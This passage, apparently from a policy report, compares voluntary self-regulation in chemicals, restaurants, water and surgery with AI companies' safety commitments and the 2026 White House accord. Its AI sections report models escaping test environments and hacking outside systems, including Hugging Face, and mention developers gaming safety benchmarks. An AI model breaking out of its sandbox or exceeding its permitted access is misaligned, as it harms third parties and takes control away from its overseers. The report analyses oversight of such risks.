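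*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) applied this approach to emissions, also using instruments to correct for selection, and found no statistically discernible effect on average. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) examined the probability and severity of accidents, and its average estimate was also statistically insignificant.

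| Study | Years | Plants | Outcome | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| King and Lenox | 1987–1996 | 3,606 | Toxic emissions | Members improved more slowly |
| Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, final version | 1988–2001 | 3,278 | Toxic emissions | Membership raised pollution by 15.9% |
| Finger and Gamper-Rabindran | 1988–2001 | 2,963 | Serious accidents | Membership reduced accidents |
| Vidovic and colleagues | 1996–2010 | 821 | Toxic emissions | No clear effect of adding audits |
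| Li and colleagues | 1996–2010 | 1,136 | Accidents | No clear effect of adding audits |

The last two studies estimate only the effect of adding compulsory audits to a program that members had already joined, so they do not contradict the finding that membership reduced accidents in the 1990s. Serious accidents are also so rare that a modest improvement could easily go undetected in a sample of this size.

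The audits might have added little for several reasons. More than 60 per cent of members had already been through the voluntary peer review, so for many of them an outside audit was a smaller change than it sounds. Auditors also checked only whether a company had a system for setting and pursuing goals, so a company with modest goals could pass. King and Lenox had hoped that independent certifiers would separate clean firms from dirty ones and make sanctions possible. The ACC introduced the certifiers, but the audits set no limit on emissions, and the ACC has not published any penalty for failing one.

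### The industry's reply and its own figures

When Lenox's findings received attention in 2002, the industry responded that it had replaced the old codes and added third-party verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). That is a fair objection to using King and Lenox's results against the current program, but it does not show that the current program performs better, and the two certification studies provide little evidence that it does.

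The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care® Environmental Performance By The Numbers* lists a 6 per cent reduction in hazardous air pollutants, a 39 per cent reduction in the intensity of sulphur oxide emissions and a 14 per cent reduction in greenhouse gas intensity. It gives no starting year for these changes and no figures for non-members. Intensity means emissions relative to output, so it can fall while total emissions rise. A company that cut its intensity by 5 per cent and increased production by 10 per cent would emit about 4.5 per cent more.

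The industry makes a much bolder claim about safety. 3E reported, based on an interview with ACC chief executive Chris Jahn, that ACC members are three times safer than chemical companies outside the association and four times safer than manufacturers in general. This is in the same direction as Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's result. But the article does not explain how the ratios were calculated, and members differ from other chemical firms in size, products and resources, which could affect their safety records regardless of membership.

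## Natural experiments: what public reporting does to firms' behaviour

Chemical companies chose whether to join Responsible Care, so researchers had to correct for selection effects. Firms have no such choice when a law forces them to publish their safety records. The main danger in comparing firms before and after such a law is that something else may have changed at the same time.

In the earlier inequality, publication raises q, the chance that outsiders discover a failure to comply, and may raise F, what the firm loses if they do. But a published figure usually changes a firm's behaviour only if someone reads it, can compare it with other firms' figures, and can respond in a way that matters to the firm, such as by buying elsewhere or tightening a permit.

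### Customers who can go elsewhere

Restaurant hygiene grades in Los Angeles County illustrate these steps. In November 1997 a television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens. The county had inspected restaurants for years, and in January 1998 it began giving them a letter grade after each inspection, on a card to display in the window. A score of 90 or more out of 100 earned an A, 80 to 89 a B, and 70 to 79 a C. Customers could now compare the grades of nearby restaurants before choosing where to eat.

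Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), combined the county's inspection results with tax records for 13,544 restaurants. After allowing for changes in the scoring rules, they found that compulsory grade cards raised scores by 5.3 per cent. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not respond to changes in its hygiene. Afterwards, revenue rose by 5.7 per cent, or nearly $15,000 a year on average, at restaurants with an A, rose by 0.7 per cent at those with a B, and fell by 1 per cent at those with a C.

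Jin and Leslie also estimated that the cards cut hospital admissions for food poisoning by 20 per cent. Officials and commentators elsewhere often cited this result to argue for grading, but it has not held up. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, examined a much longer run of hospital records, along with reports of confirmed illnesses. They found that a large salmonella outbreak, apparently caused mainly by contamination at one egg ranch, had struck Southern California before the cards appeared and was already subsiding. In 1998 the salmonella rate fell by about 20 per cent in Los Angeles, but by 41 per cent in Orange County, which did not grade restaurants. When Ho and colleagues applied the original method to the rest of Southern California, they found much the same "effect", although no county there had changed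 its grading policy.

In a reply under the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) confirmed that hospital admissions fell markedly compared with central and northern California, but not significantly compared with the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the Los Angeles rule might also have benefited neighbouring counties. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, questioned whether grading in one county could have had such a large effect across the whole region at once. Grading also could not explain why salmonella had been declining since the mid-1990s.

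New York City's restaurant grades may have done more for health. Food Safety News' *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce Salmonella illnesses in New York City* (2018) describes a study which found that salmonella infections fell by 5.3 per cent a year relative to the rest of the state after grading began. But the same kind of comparison, between a city and the rest of its state, proved unreliable in Los Angeles. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, so the evidence that grades influenced customers is stronger than the evidence that they prevented illness.

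### Customers who can't go elsewhere

Disclosure seems to have improved drinking water, even though households can't easily change their water supplier. A 1996 law required every American community water system to produce an annual report on contaminants and violations, starting with the figures for 1998. Suppliers serving at least 10,000 people had to mail the report to their customers, while smaller ones only had to make it available.

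*Information Disclosure and Drinking Water Quality* describes how Bennear and Olmstead used this difference to measure the effect of mailing the reports. Their original study, *The impacts of the "right to know"* (2008), covered 517 water systems in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. Before the rule, a large supplier committed a violation about once every two years. Mailing the reports reduced violations by 30 to 44 per cent, to roughly one every three years, and serious health violations by 40 to 57 per cent.

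In a national study of more than 46,000 water systems, *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?*, Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2022) also estimated a large reduction. Disclosure cut health-related violations by about 33 per cent, by their estimate, and the effect lasted at least four years. But they found no robust evidence that mailing the report worked better than simply making it available. Every community system came under the rule in the same year, so the national estimate depends heavily on comparing the years before the rule with the years after it, and other changes during that period could have affected the result.

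It is unclear why suppliers improved. After the Massachusetts study, Bennear and Olmstead suspected political pressure from customers. They thought suppliers were unlikely to have learned much from the reports, because suppliers already had to report violations to the state. If customers were applying pressure, one might expect suppliers' responses to vary with their customers' demographics or politics, but the national study found that they did not. Baker and colleagues therefore think it more likely that measuring and reporting their performance led suppliers to improve their methods, though they had no data to test this. If they are right, measuring and reporting its performance can make a firm safer even if few people read the report.

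The violations in these reports were already illegal, and regulators could already act on them. The studies therefore show that publicity can strengthen a legal standard, but not that it can replace one.

### Investors and regulators as the audience

The Toxics Release Inventory, the database King and Lenox used to study chemical companies, published figures on pollution that was mostly legal. A 1986 law required manufacturing plants with at least ten full-time employees to report their releases of any listed substance they made or used above a threshold amount. The list began with about 300 substances. Nobody had tracked these releases nationally before 1987, and no federal rules limited toxic emissions as such.

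Drivers buying petrol have little reason to look up a refinery's emissions, so researchers studied investors instead. *Pollution as News* (Hamilton 1995) examined the first release of the data, in June 1989. Journalists were more likely to write about companies that reported more pollution. Reporting companies' shares also did worse than expected, with an average loss in stock value of $4.1 million on the first day. That would be about 0.4 per cent of the value of a $1 billion company.

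In *Information as Regulation*, Konar and Cohen (1997) found that the companies whose shares fell most when the data came out went on to cut their emissions more than others in the same industry. This is consistent with managers responding to shareholders. But companies with alarming figures may also have had more emissions that were cheap to cut, or faced more pressure from regulators, in which case they would have cut more whatever investors did.

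It is also unclear whether the data caused the share prices to fall. *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions* (Bui, 2005) points out that the early studies treated each company's fall as separate evidence, although all the figures came out on the same day. Any other bad news for polluting industries that day would have hurt many of these companies at once. When Bui corrected for this, petroleum companies showed no significant loss. Investors elsewhere may react differently. *On the Obligation to Provide Environmental Information in the 21st century* (Massier and Römer, 2012) found that listed German companies lost value when a European emissions register came out.

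Reported toxic releases fell by more than 45 per cent between 1988 and 1994, but it is hard to know how much of the fall was real, or how much was due to disclosure. Companies supplied their own figures, and the government checked samples of only about 50 plants. The first year's data were unreliable, and some companies reported totals smaller than the sum of the figures that made them up. There are no figures from before 1987, so nobody can tell whether releases were already falling.

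Bui examined petroleum refineries more closely and concluded that they had become cleaner rather than simply switching to substances missing from the list. But much of the improvement was a by-product of conventional rules on other air pollutants, because spending on equipment to control those pollutants also reduced toxic releases. Refineries also released less in states with their own targets for toxic pollution. Bui therefore thinks that the inventory worked mainly by giving state and local governments data they could use to regulate. Cohen (2001), in *Information as a Policy Instrument in Protecting the Environment*, however, credits the inventory with a significant voluntary reduction beyond what the law required.

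Later work on environmental ratings also suggests that regulators matter. Lyon and Shimshack, in *Do investors care about green ratings*, found that the ratings seemed to affect companies more by prompting pressure from activists and regulators than through investors' own preference for green firms. They were cautious about this explanation, but it fits Bui's findings.

### Improving the figure instead of the safety

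The most harmful example of gaming comes from heart surgery. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for coronary bypass operations, first by hospital and later also by surgeon. The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but a surgeon who examines a patient can see risks that are not in the records.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 20 of a surgeon's 100 patients have such hidden risks. Of these 20, 10 per cent would die after surgery and 20 per cent without it. Among the other 80, 1 per cent would die after surgery. If the surgeon operates on everyone, an average of 2.8 patients die, and the published rate is 2.8 per cent. If the surgeon turns the 20 away, the published rate falls to 1 per cent, but an average of 4.8 of the 100 patients die.

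Earlier studies looked only at patients who had bypass surgery and found dramatic improvements. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) avoided that mistake by following all elderly heart attack patients in the federal Medicare program from 1987 to 1994, whether or not they had surgery. It compared trends in the two states with report cards to trends elsewhere. Surgeons did more bypasses after the report cards appeared, but the increase was only among healthier patients. Among patients who had already been in hospital the year before their heart attack, the share readmitted with heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points, from a base of 9.4 per cent.

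One clear benefit of the report cards was that more of the sickest patients went to teaching hospitals, where they probably received better care. But costs rose and sicker patients did worse, so Dranove and colleagues concluded that the cards did more harm than good, at least at first. In a survey they cite, 63 per cent of cardiac surgeons said the cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates for bypass surgery.

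Inspectors can distort a measure too. After Los Angeles introduced its grades, unusually many restaurants scored exactly 90, the lowest score that earned an A. Jin and Leslie think inspectors more likely overlooked a violation to spare these restaurants a B, though some restaurants may have improved just enough to reach 90. According to the Transparency Policy Project, Daniel Ho's research also found grade inflation in San Diego and large inconsistencies between inspectors in New York.

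Firms that collect their own data have more opportunities to make their results look better than they are. Baker and colleagues cite earlier evidence that water systems timed or chose their samples to avoid detecting violations, but could not check for this nationally. Factories reporting to the Toxics Release Inventory could lower their total emissions by cutting relatively mild chemicals released in large amounts, without cutting the most harmful ones. Doshi, Dowell and Toffel found that when the government added chemicals to the list, large firms reduced their total emissions but did not significantly reduce the most harmful ones.

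Public reporting does not always lead to gaming, however. Water suppliers could have reduced bacteria by adding more disinfectant, which can create chemicals that may cause cancer. Baker and colleagues looked for evidence that suppliers had traded one hazard for the other and found none. Suppliers had to report violations of the legal limit on either hazard, so reducing one by increasing the other would have gained them little.

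AI developers could game a published safety score in similar ways. A company could train its models on questions like those in a well-known test, or stop testing them for the dangers on which they do worst.

### When a firm chooses what to publish

The law required nearly all of these disclosures, whereas a non-binding program would have to rely on firms that agree to publish. Economic theory suggests they might, through a process called unravelling. Suppose five firms have verified safety scores of 90, 80, 70, 60 and 50, and customers assume that any firm that keeps its score secret has the average score of all the firms that do. The average is 70 at first, so the firms with 90 and 80 publish. The average of the other three is 60, so the firm with 70 publishes too. The firm with 60 then publishes to distinguish itself from the last firm, and customers can infer that the last firm has the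 lowest score.

Los Angeles provided a partial test, because some cities in the county were slow to adopt the display rule. Restaurants in those cities received the same inspections and cards but could choose whether to show them. Their scores rose by 3.9 per cent, not far below the 5.3 per cent rise where display was compulsory. The distribution of scores was also very similar under the two systems.

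Jin and Leslie caution against drawing strong conclusions from this. Many restaurants probably expected display to become compulsory soon, and by the end of 1998 it was compulsory in cities with 80 per cent of the restaurants in the sample. The restaurants may therefore have been responding to the prospect of a law.

Customers in those cities also did not treat a missing card as a bad sign. Jin and Leslie suggest that, because news reports had emphasized the compulsory rule, diners thought a restaurant without a card had not yet been inspected. Restaurants with an A gained only 3.3 per cent in revenue, and those with a B or C did not do significantly worse. Restaurants could therefore hide a poor grade without losing much revenue, and they gained less from being careful.

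Even these restaurants had much less freedom than a company that writes its own safety report. The county chose the test, carried it out and printed the result, and the restaurant decided only whether to display it. An AI company that reports voluntarily may choose the test, the tester and the publication date. The American Chemistry Council's pollution figures show the problem with this freedom, because they give percentage reductions without a starting year.

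Companies could voluntarily give up some of this freedom in advance. For example, an AI developer could announce which tests it will run before each release and promise to publish every result on a fixed date. If a result were missing, readers would know that the company had either skipped the test or withheld the result, and either would be a reason for suspicion.

### What makes reporting useful

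The Los Angeles cards influenced customers because every restaurant used the same scale, a county inspector set the score, and diners could eat elsewhere. The water reports and the Toxics Release Inventory each lacked at least one of these features.

| Disclosure | Common measure | Who produced the figures | Who could respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant grades | One letter, based on a score out of 100 | County inspectors | Diners |
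| Water reports | Legal limits for each contaminant | Suppliers, under legal monitoring rules | Residents and regulators |
| Toxics Release Inventory | Quantity of each listed substance | Factories, with few outside checks | Investors, campaigners and regulators |
| Surgeon report cards | Death rate adjusted for illness | State agencies | Patients, other doctors and insurers |

A common measure for comparing firms works best when the people using it all want the same thing. Leslie told Stanford GSB (2005) that a single grade would suit health insurers less well than restaurants, because some people want the cheapest cover and others want the best care. Most people would agree that an AI model should not help someone build a biological weapon, so a common measure of that risk might be useful. A single grade for "AI safety" would combine that risk with privacy, bias and reliability, and a company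 could raise its grade by improving whichever was easiest.

Outside verification matters most when firms can easily adjust their own figures, as they could with the Toxics Release Inventory. But the surgeon report cards had a common measure, outside checks and an influential audience, and they still did harm. Checking a figure does not help if a firm can improve the figure more easily than it can improve safety. The heart attack study suggests that measuring results for everyone at risk, not only for the cases a firm selects, would partly solve this problem. For an AI company, that might mean testing the models it uses internally as well as those it releases.

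Reporting can put pressure on a firm without reaching the general public. INPO's confidential ratings go to few people, but these include a plant's chief executive and its insurer. Chatbot users can switch products easily, but they may know little about a developer's internal security and bear only a small part of the harm if it fails. Large business customers, insurers and regulators can demand more detail and penalise a company more heavily for refusing to provide it. Outside groups can also compare companies in safety scorecards, but they need reliable information from inside the companies to judge practices the public can't see.

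## The record of AI companies' voluntary safety commitments

AI companies have publicly made safety promises to governments since 2023. Their conduct since then is the most direct evidence of what they do when no law compels them.

### The 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023 President Biden hosted seven AI companies at the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), they made eight commitments:

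- to test their systems before release, partly with independent experts
- to share information about managing risks with one another, governments, researchers and civil society
- to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft
- to help outsiders find and report vulnerabilities
- to develop ways of telling users when content is AI-generated
- to publish their systems' capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses
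- to give priority to research on risks to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy
- to build AI that helps with society's greatest challenges

Some of these commitments are much easier to check than others. Outsiders can see whether a company has published a report on a new model, but not how well it guards the model's weights. Almost any AI company could claim to meet the commitment to help with society's greatest challenges. The fact sheet set no penalties for breaking the commitments.

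The voluntary commitments initially had a government backstop. When they were announced, the Biden administration said it was preparing an executive order and would pursue legislation. Biden signed the order in October 2023, which required developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results. Trump revoked it in January 2025, and Congress had not passed a law to replace it. By then, nine more companies had made the same commitments, eight in September 2023 and Apple in July 2024.

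### How well the companies kept their promises

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments. They gave credit only for conduct that companies had publicly disclosed. The average score was 52 per cent, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent.

The companies scored worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17 per cent. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, so the other five averaged about 54 per cent.

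A company that scored zero may have protected its weights well but published nothing about it, perhaps for fear of helping thieves. But a company can describe its general precautions, or have an outside auditor confirm them, without giving away anything useful to a thief. Wang and colleagues conclude that companies making public commitments should disclose how they meet them, in a form that others can verify.

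The scores may also be too high for some companies, because a company can describe a good process and then ignore it. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) recounts a September 2026 *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Those events came after the study, so they don't contradict OpenAI's score, but a rubric based on public documents probably wouldn't have reflected them.

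It is also hard to tell how much the commitments changed companies' behavior, because every company in the study had signed and there were no non-signatories to compare them with. Companies also had commercial reasons to test their products and keep their model weights from competitors, so they might have done much of this without the commitments.

Vague wording has caused some disputes about compliance. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first safety report on the model about three weeks later. Google called the March version experimental, so whether it had broken its promise to report on its systems depended on what counted as a release.

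Companies have also missed fixed deadlines, where compliance is easier to judge. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks by the next summit, in February 2025. Four more joined later. By the end of 2025, 12 companies had published one, according to METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Musk's company xAI published a draft in time for the summit and said it would finish the framework within three months, but took six.

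### Safety scorecards

Several outside groups now grade AI companies regularly. The best-known scorecard is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. The institute's staff collect evidence on each company from public documents and a questionnaire, and a panel of independent experts assigns the grades. SaferAI, a French non-profit, rates how well companies identify, measure and control risks. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a university project led from Stanford, scores only what companies disclose.

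| Scorecard | How it is made | Results |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index, December 2025 | Experts grade eight companies on 35 indicators | Anthropic and OpenAI C+, Google DeepMind C, the other five in the D range |
| SaferAI ratings, July 2025 | Analysts score risk management as a percentage | Anthropic 35, OpenAI 33, Meta 22, Google DeepMind 20, xAI 18 |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index, December 2025 | Researchers check 100 items of disclosure at 13 companies | Average about 40, from 14 for xAI and Midjourney to 95 for IBM |

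AI companies' safety grades are low, especially for the most serious risks. In the AI Safety Index, no company scored above a D for its plans to prevent advanced AI from escaping human control.

The scorecards don't yet provide a common measure like the one that made restaurant grades easy to use. Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind in SaferAI's ratings but much lower in the AI Safety Index. Both results can be reasonable, since the scorecards weigh different things, but a company with a poor grade can point to a better one elsewhere. Scores are also hard to compare over time. The transparency index's average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, but its researchers had also revised the indicators and changed the group of companies.

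All three scorecards depend heavily on what companies choose to reveal. None of these groups can send a team to inspect a laboratory, as INPO does at nuclear plants. A low grade also does a company little harm unless a customer, insurer or regulator acts on it.

### The Frontier Model Forum

The AI industry's closest equivalent to INPO is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum identifies best practices, supports safety research, and helps companies share information with one another and with governments and researchers.

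The Forum's entry conditions are light. When the founders announced it, they said members must develop and deploy frontier models (the most capable ones), show a strong commitment to safety and be willing to contribute to the Forum's work. They announced no inspections or minimum standard of performance. Even the early version of Responsible Care was a little stricter, because it required chemical companies to grade themselves against its codes every year.

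One of the Forum's technical reports describes how companies carry out frontier capability assessments, which test whether a model could act autonomously in dangerous ways or help someone build a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon or mount a serious cyberattack. The Forum presents the report as a snapshot of current practice in a fast-moving field. A newer company can learn how to run the tests from such a report, but the report doesn't oblige any company to run them.

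Members exchange more sensitive information in private. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its member companies had signed an agreement to share information about flaws that could let someone defeat a model's safeguards, threats such as attempts to break into or manipulate a system, and worrying new capabilities. If one company finds a trick that makes its model explain how to produce a nerve agent, it can warn the others before anyone tries it on their models.

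Companies have good reason to take part in such exchanges because each member gets useful warnings from the others. But a member could receive warnings and send few of its own. The public can't see how much each company contributes, and the Forum has not announced any penalty for contributing little.

### The 2025 joint evaluation

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models and published the results that August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company relaxed some of its usual safeguards for the other, so that the tests would show how the models themselves behaved.

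Anthropic and OpenAI each reported faults in the other's models. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 much more willing than its own models to cooperate with harmful requests, though o3 behaved at least as well as Claude in most of Anthropic's tests. In OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused far less often but gave more wrong answers.

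These results show one advantage of peer evaluation. Each company had designed tests for problems it had found in its own models, and those tests could expose weaknesses the other company had not looked for.

The two companies tested only models they had already released. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August, was not ready in time. This limit suited competitors because anyone can buy access to a released model. Testing an unreleased model would have shown a rival what was coming and perhaps when. Exchanging such plans can also create antitrust problems.

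But the restriction made the exercise less useful for preventing accidents, because millions of people might already have been using a model by the time the evaluators found a fault in it. The evaluators also examined only the models, whereas an INPO team watches the staff at work and judges the managers. Neither company learned how well the other protected its model weights or how the other's executives responded to warnings from their own safety staff.

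### The 2026 accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI.) The company signatories were Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Greg Brockman (OpenAI), Jensen Huang (Nvidia), Elon Musk (xAI), Sundar Pichai (Google) and Mark Zuckerberg (Meta). Later reports list SpaceX instead of xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed in 2023, did not sign this time.

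The accord calls for four layers of controls and audits, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes at length:

1. Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. The controls cover areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and must ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
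2. An internal team checks that the controls are working and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

The clause about hacking followed incidents at three of the signatories. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed tests in which models exceeded their intended limits (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026).

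The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though it acknowledges that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that nobody announced a way to enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that he was also considering a ten-person board to police AI safety but did not say who might sit on it.

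The accord goes further than the 2023 commitments in some ways. The 2023 testing promise covered systems awaiting release, whereas the accord covers models in training, when several of the recent incidents could have begun. The accord also makes specific people responsible for finding faults, and they send their reports to the directors. At the Peach Bottom nuclear plant, INPO wrote to the directors only after failing for years to persuade the executives.

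However, none of the four layers specifies how dangerous a model must be before a company has to delay or withdraw it. The auditor checks whether a company's controls work as the company intended, so a company with lax controls could pass. Responsible Care's audits had the same weakness. The auditors' reports also go to the board committee, not to the public or the other signatories. Committees' power to act on the reports will vary. At Meta, for example, Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes and could replace directors who opposed him.

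### The December deadlines

The accord originally had no dates. On December 3, 2026, the companies met with the Super Intelligence Force, the administration's AI task force, and agreed on dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them from a White House statement.

| Deadline | What each company has committed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
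| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim for a committee of independent directors to have met and reviewed the company's compliance |

The dates make the accord easier to check. If a company has not named an auditor by New Year, journalists and the task force can ask why. But the last item is only an aim, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

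Companies must hire their auditors a month before they need to have minimum standards for the auditors to apply. An auditor whose client is still writing its standards might persuade it to make them stricter, but might also hesitate to demand much from a company that pays its fees and could hire someone else. Each company sets its own internal standards, so six auditors could approve six quite different levels of safety.

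All six companies could have met every deadline by the end of January without changing how they test or release any model. Meeting the deadlines shows that a company has set up the right offices, but it will take longer to learn whether those offices can stop a dangerous project.

### How outside bodies can give the pledges force

On the day the companies agreed to the deadlines, the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance on how prosecutors will judge the compliance programs of companies that develop, deploy or use AI. If a company comes under criminal investigation, its efforts to prevent misconduct can affect whether prosecutors charge it.

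In a nine-page memo that cites the accord, the Justice Department says it expects companies to have rigorous internal controls and to find and fix problems quickly, according to *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026). Companies should be ready to explain what their AI is authorised to do, how they track its risks and how managers learn of incidents. Prosecutors may give credit for a serious program even if it failed to prevent the misconduct. Instructing an AI system to follow the law is not enough to show that a program works.

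Suppose prosecutors investigate a company after its AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers. If the company has an internal safety team, an outside auditor and records showing that managers acted on warnings, it has evidence that it took the danger seriously. If it promised those things in September and never put them in place, prosecutors may ask what its executives knew. Keeping the promise therefore lowers what the company stands to lose in an accident, which is a term in the inequality from the theory section.

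The memo's guidance has little effect until prosecutors suspect a crime. It creates no new legal obligations, and unplanned behaviour by an AI system does not by itself make a company criminally liable. A company could therefore ignore the accord for years without consequences if none of its accidents led to an investigation.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, gives companies' promises more direct legal force. Each large developer must publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The law also forbids false or misleading statements about those risks or about compliance with the framework. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

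Companies can decide much of what their frameworks require, but they are answerable for a framework once they publish it. If they change it significantly, they have 30 days to publish the new version and explain the reasons. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state, and the law protects employees who report certain dangers. These provisions may reveal failures that readers could not find from the framework alone.

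*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving government the power to verify their claims. The companies have much of the technical expertise, and detailed rules could soon be out of date. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

Holding a company to its own words gives it a reason to promise less. A framework that commits to "appropriate" testing is harder to breach than one that commits to a specific test before every release. The fine is also small for the companies concerned. Only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have to publish a framework, so the fine for one violation cannot exceed 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. Bad publicity, or a lawsuit that uses the violation as evidence, could cost much more.

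Private plaintiffs have already begun to use the law in this way. OpenAI faces a class action because its AI hacked the model-sharing company Hugging Face. The main claim is under California's computer fraud law, but Duball reports that the plaintiffs also cite SB 53 to argue that the AI's autonomy is no defence.

### The proposed standards body

In July 2026, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed a Frontier AI Standards Body modelled on FINRA, the self-regulator that most American brokers must join. Companies would submit their models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Taking part would be voluntary at first, but once the process had been shown to work, companies would have to take part to deploy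 a model in the United States.

The voluntary stage would be harder to sustain. If a company replaces its best model every four months, a 30-day wait could take up a quarter of the time before the next one. A rival that skipped the review could win customers in the meantime. Companies could reduce the delay by submitting models for review while they finished other work. The legal requirement in the second stage would remove the rival's advantage.

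The industry would probably provide most of the money, which Hassabis thinks is necessary to attract good staff and pay for large-scale testing. The Council on Foreign Relations article compares this arrangement to that of the credit-rating agencies, whose income came from the companies they rated and which lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. The article proposes that neutral funders pay for writing the standards and AI companies pay for shared testing equipment. It also warns that spies would target the body because it would have early access to every leading company's models. Another problem it raises is that scientists have not yet agreed on how to measure the dangers.

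In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on AI safety. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the companies had been in discussions for several weeks and did not need an antitrust waiver to coordinate on safety, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, a smaller Canadian competitor, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports. He agreed that AI needed guardrails but objected to a few dominant companies writing them.

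That objection is serious because large companies can more easily bear the cost of a test. A hypothetical $5 million cost to prepare a model for review would be trivial for Google but large for a start-up. An AI body's founders could also choose tests that suited their own methods. FINRA guards against industry control by giving public members more board seats than industry members, and an AI body could do the same.

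*CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the head of the Super Intelligence Force, may permit industry leaders to establish a self-regulatory organisation. The administration had been considering a similar plan since July, but it was still only a possibility in October, and the organisation did not yet exist in early December. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter in December. The task force also told AI companies to report incidents, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

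### Self-regulation or binding rules

Trump's adviser David Sacks welcomed the accord as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei, who signed it, and Zuckerberg both called it only "a start". In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers the accord a positive step in many ways but thinks it leaves questions unanswered.

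The best argument for self-regulation is speed. Six companies agreed to hire auditors within about three months of signing, while Congress had spent years discussing AI without passing a comprehensive law. A voluntary program can also change its tests as soon as a new danger appears, as INPO did after Davis-Besse.

Airlines, which Lehane has cited as a precedent for companies helping one another with safety, cooperate in the United States under a federal regulator that licenses them and can ground their aircraft. INPO likewise needed the NRC's backing at Peach Bottom.

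Critics say the accord needs similar powers. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that the accord will need binding enforcement or federal oversight to succeed. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center went further, telling NPR that only robust legal liability, regulation and a fundamental change in the race between developers would reduce the risks, since the public bears the consequences of unsafe decisions.

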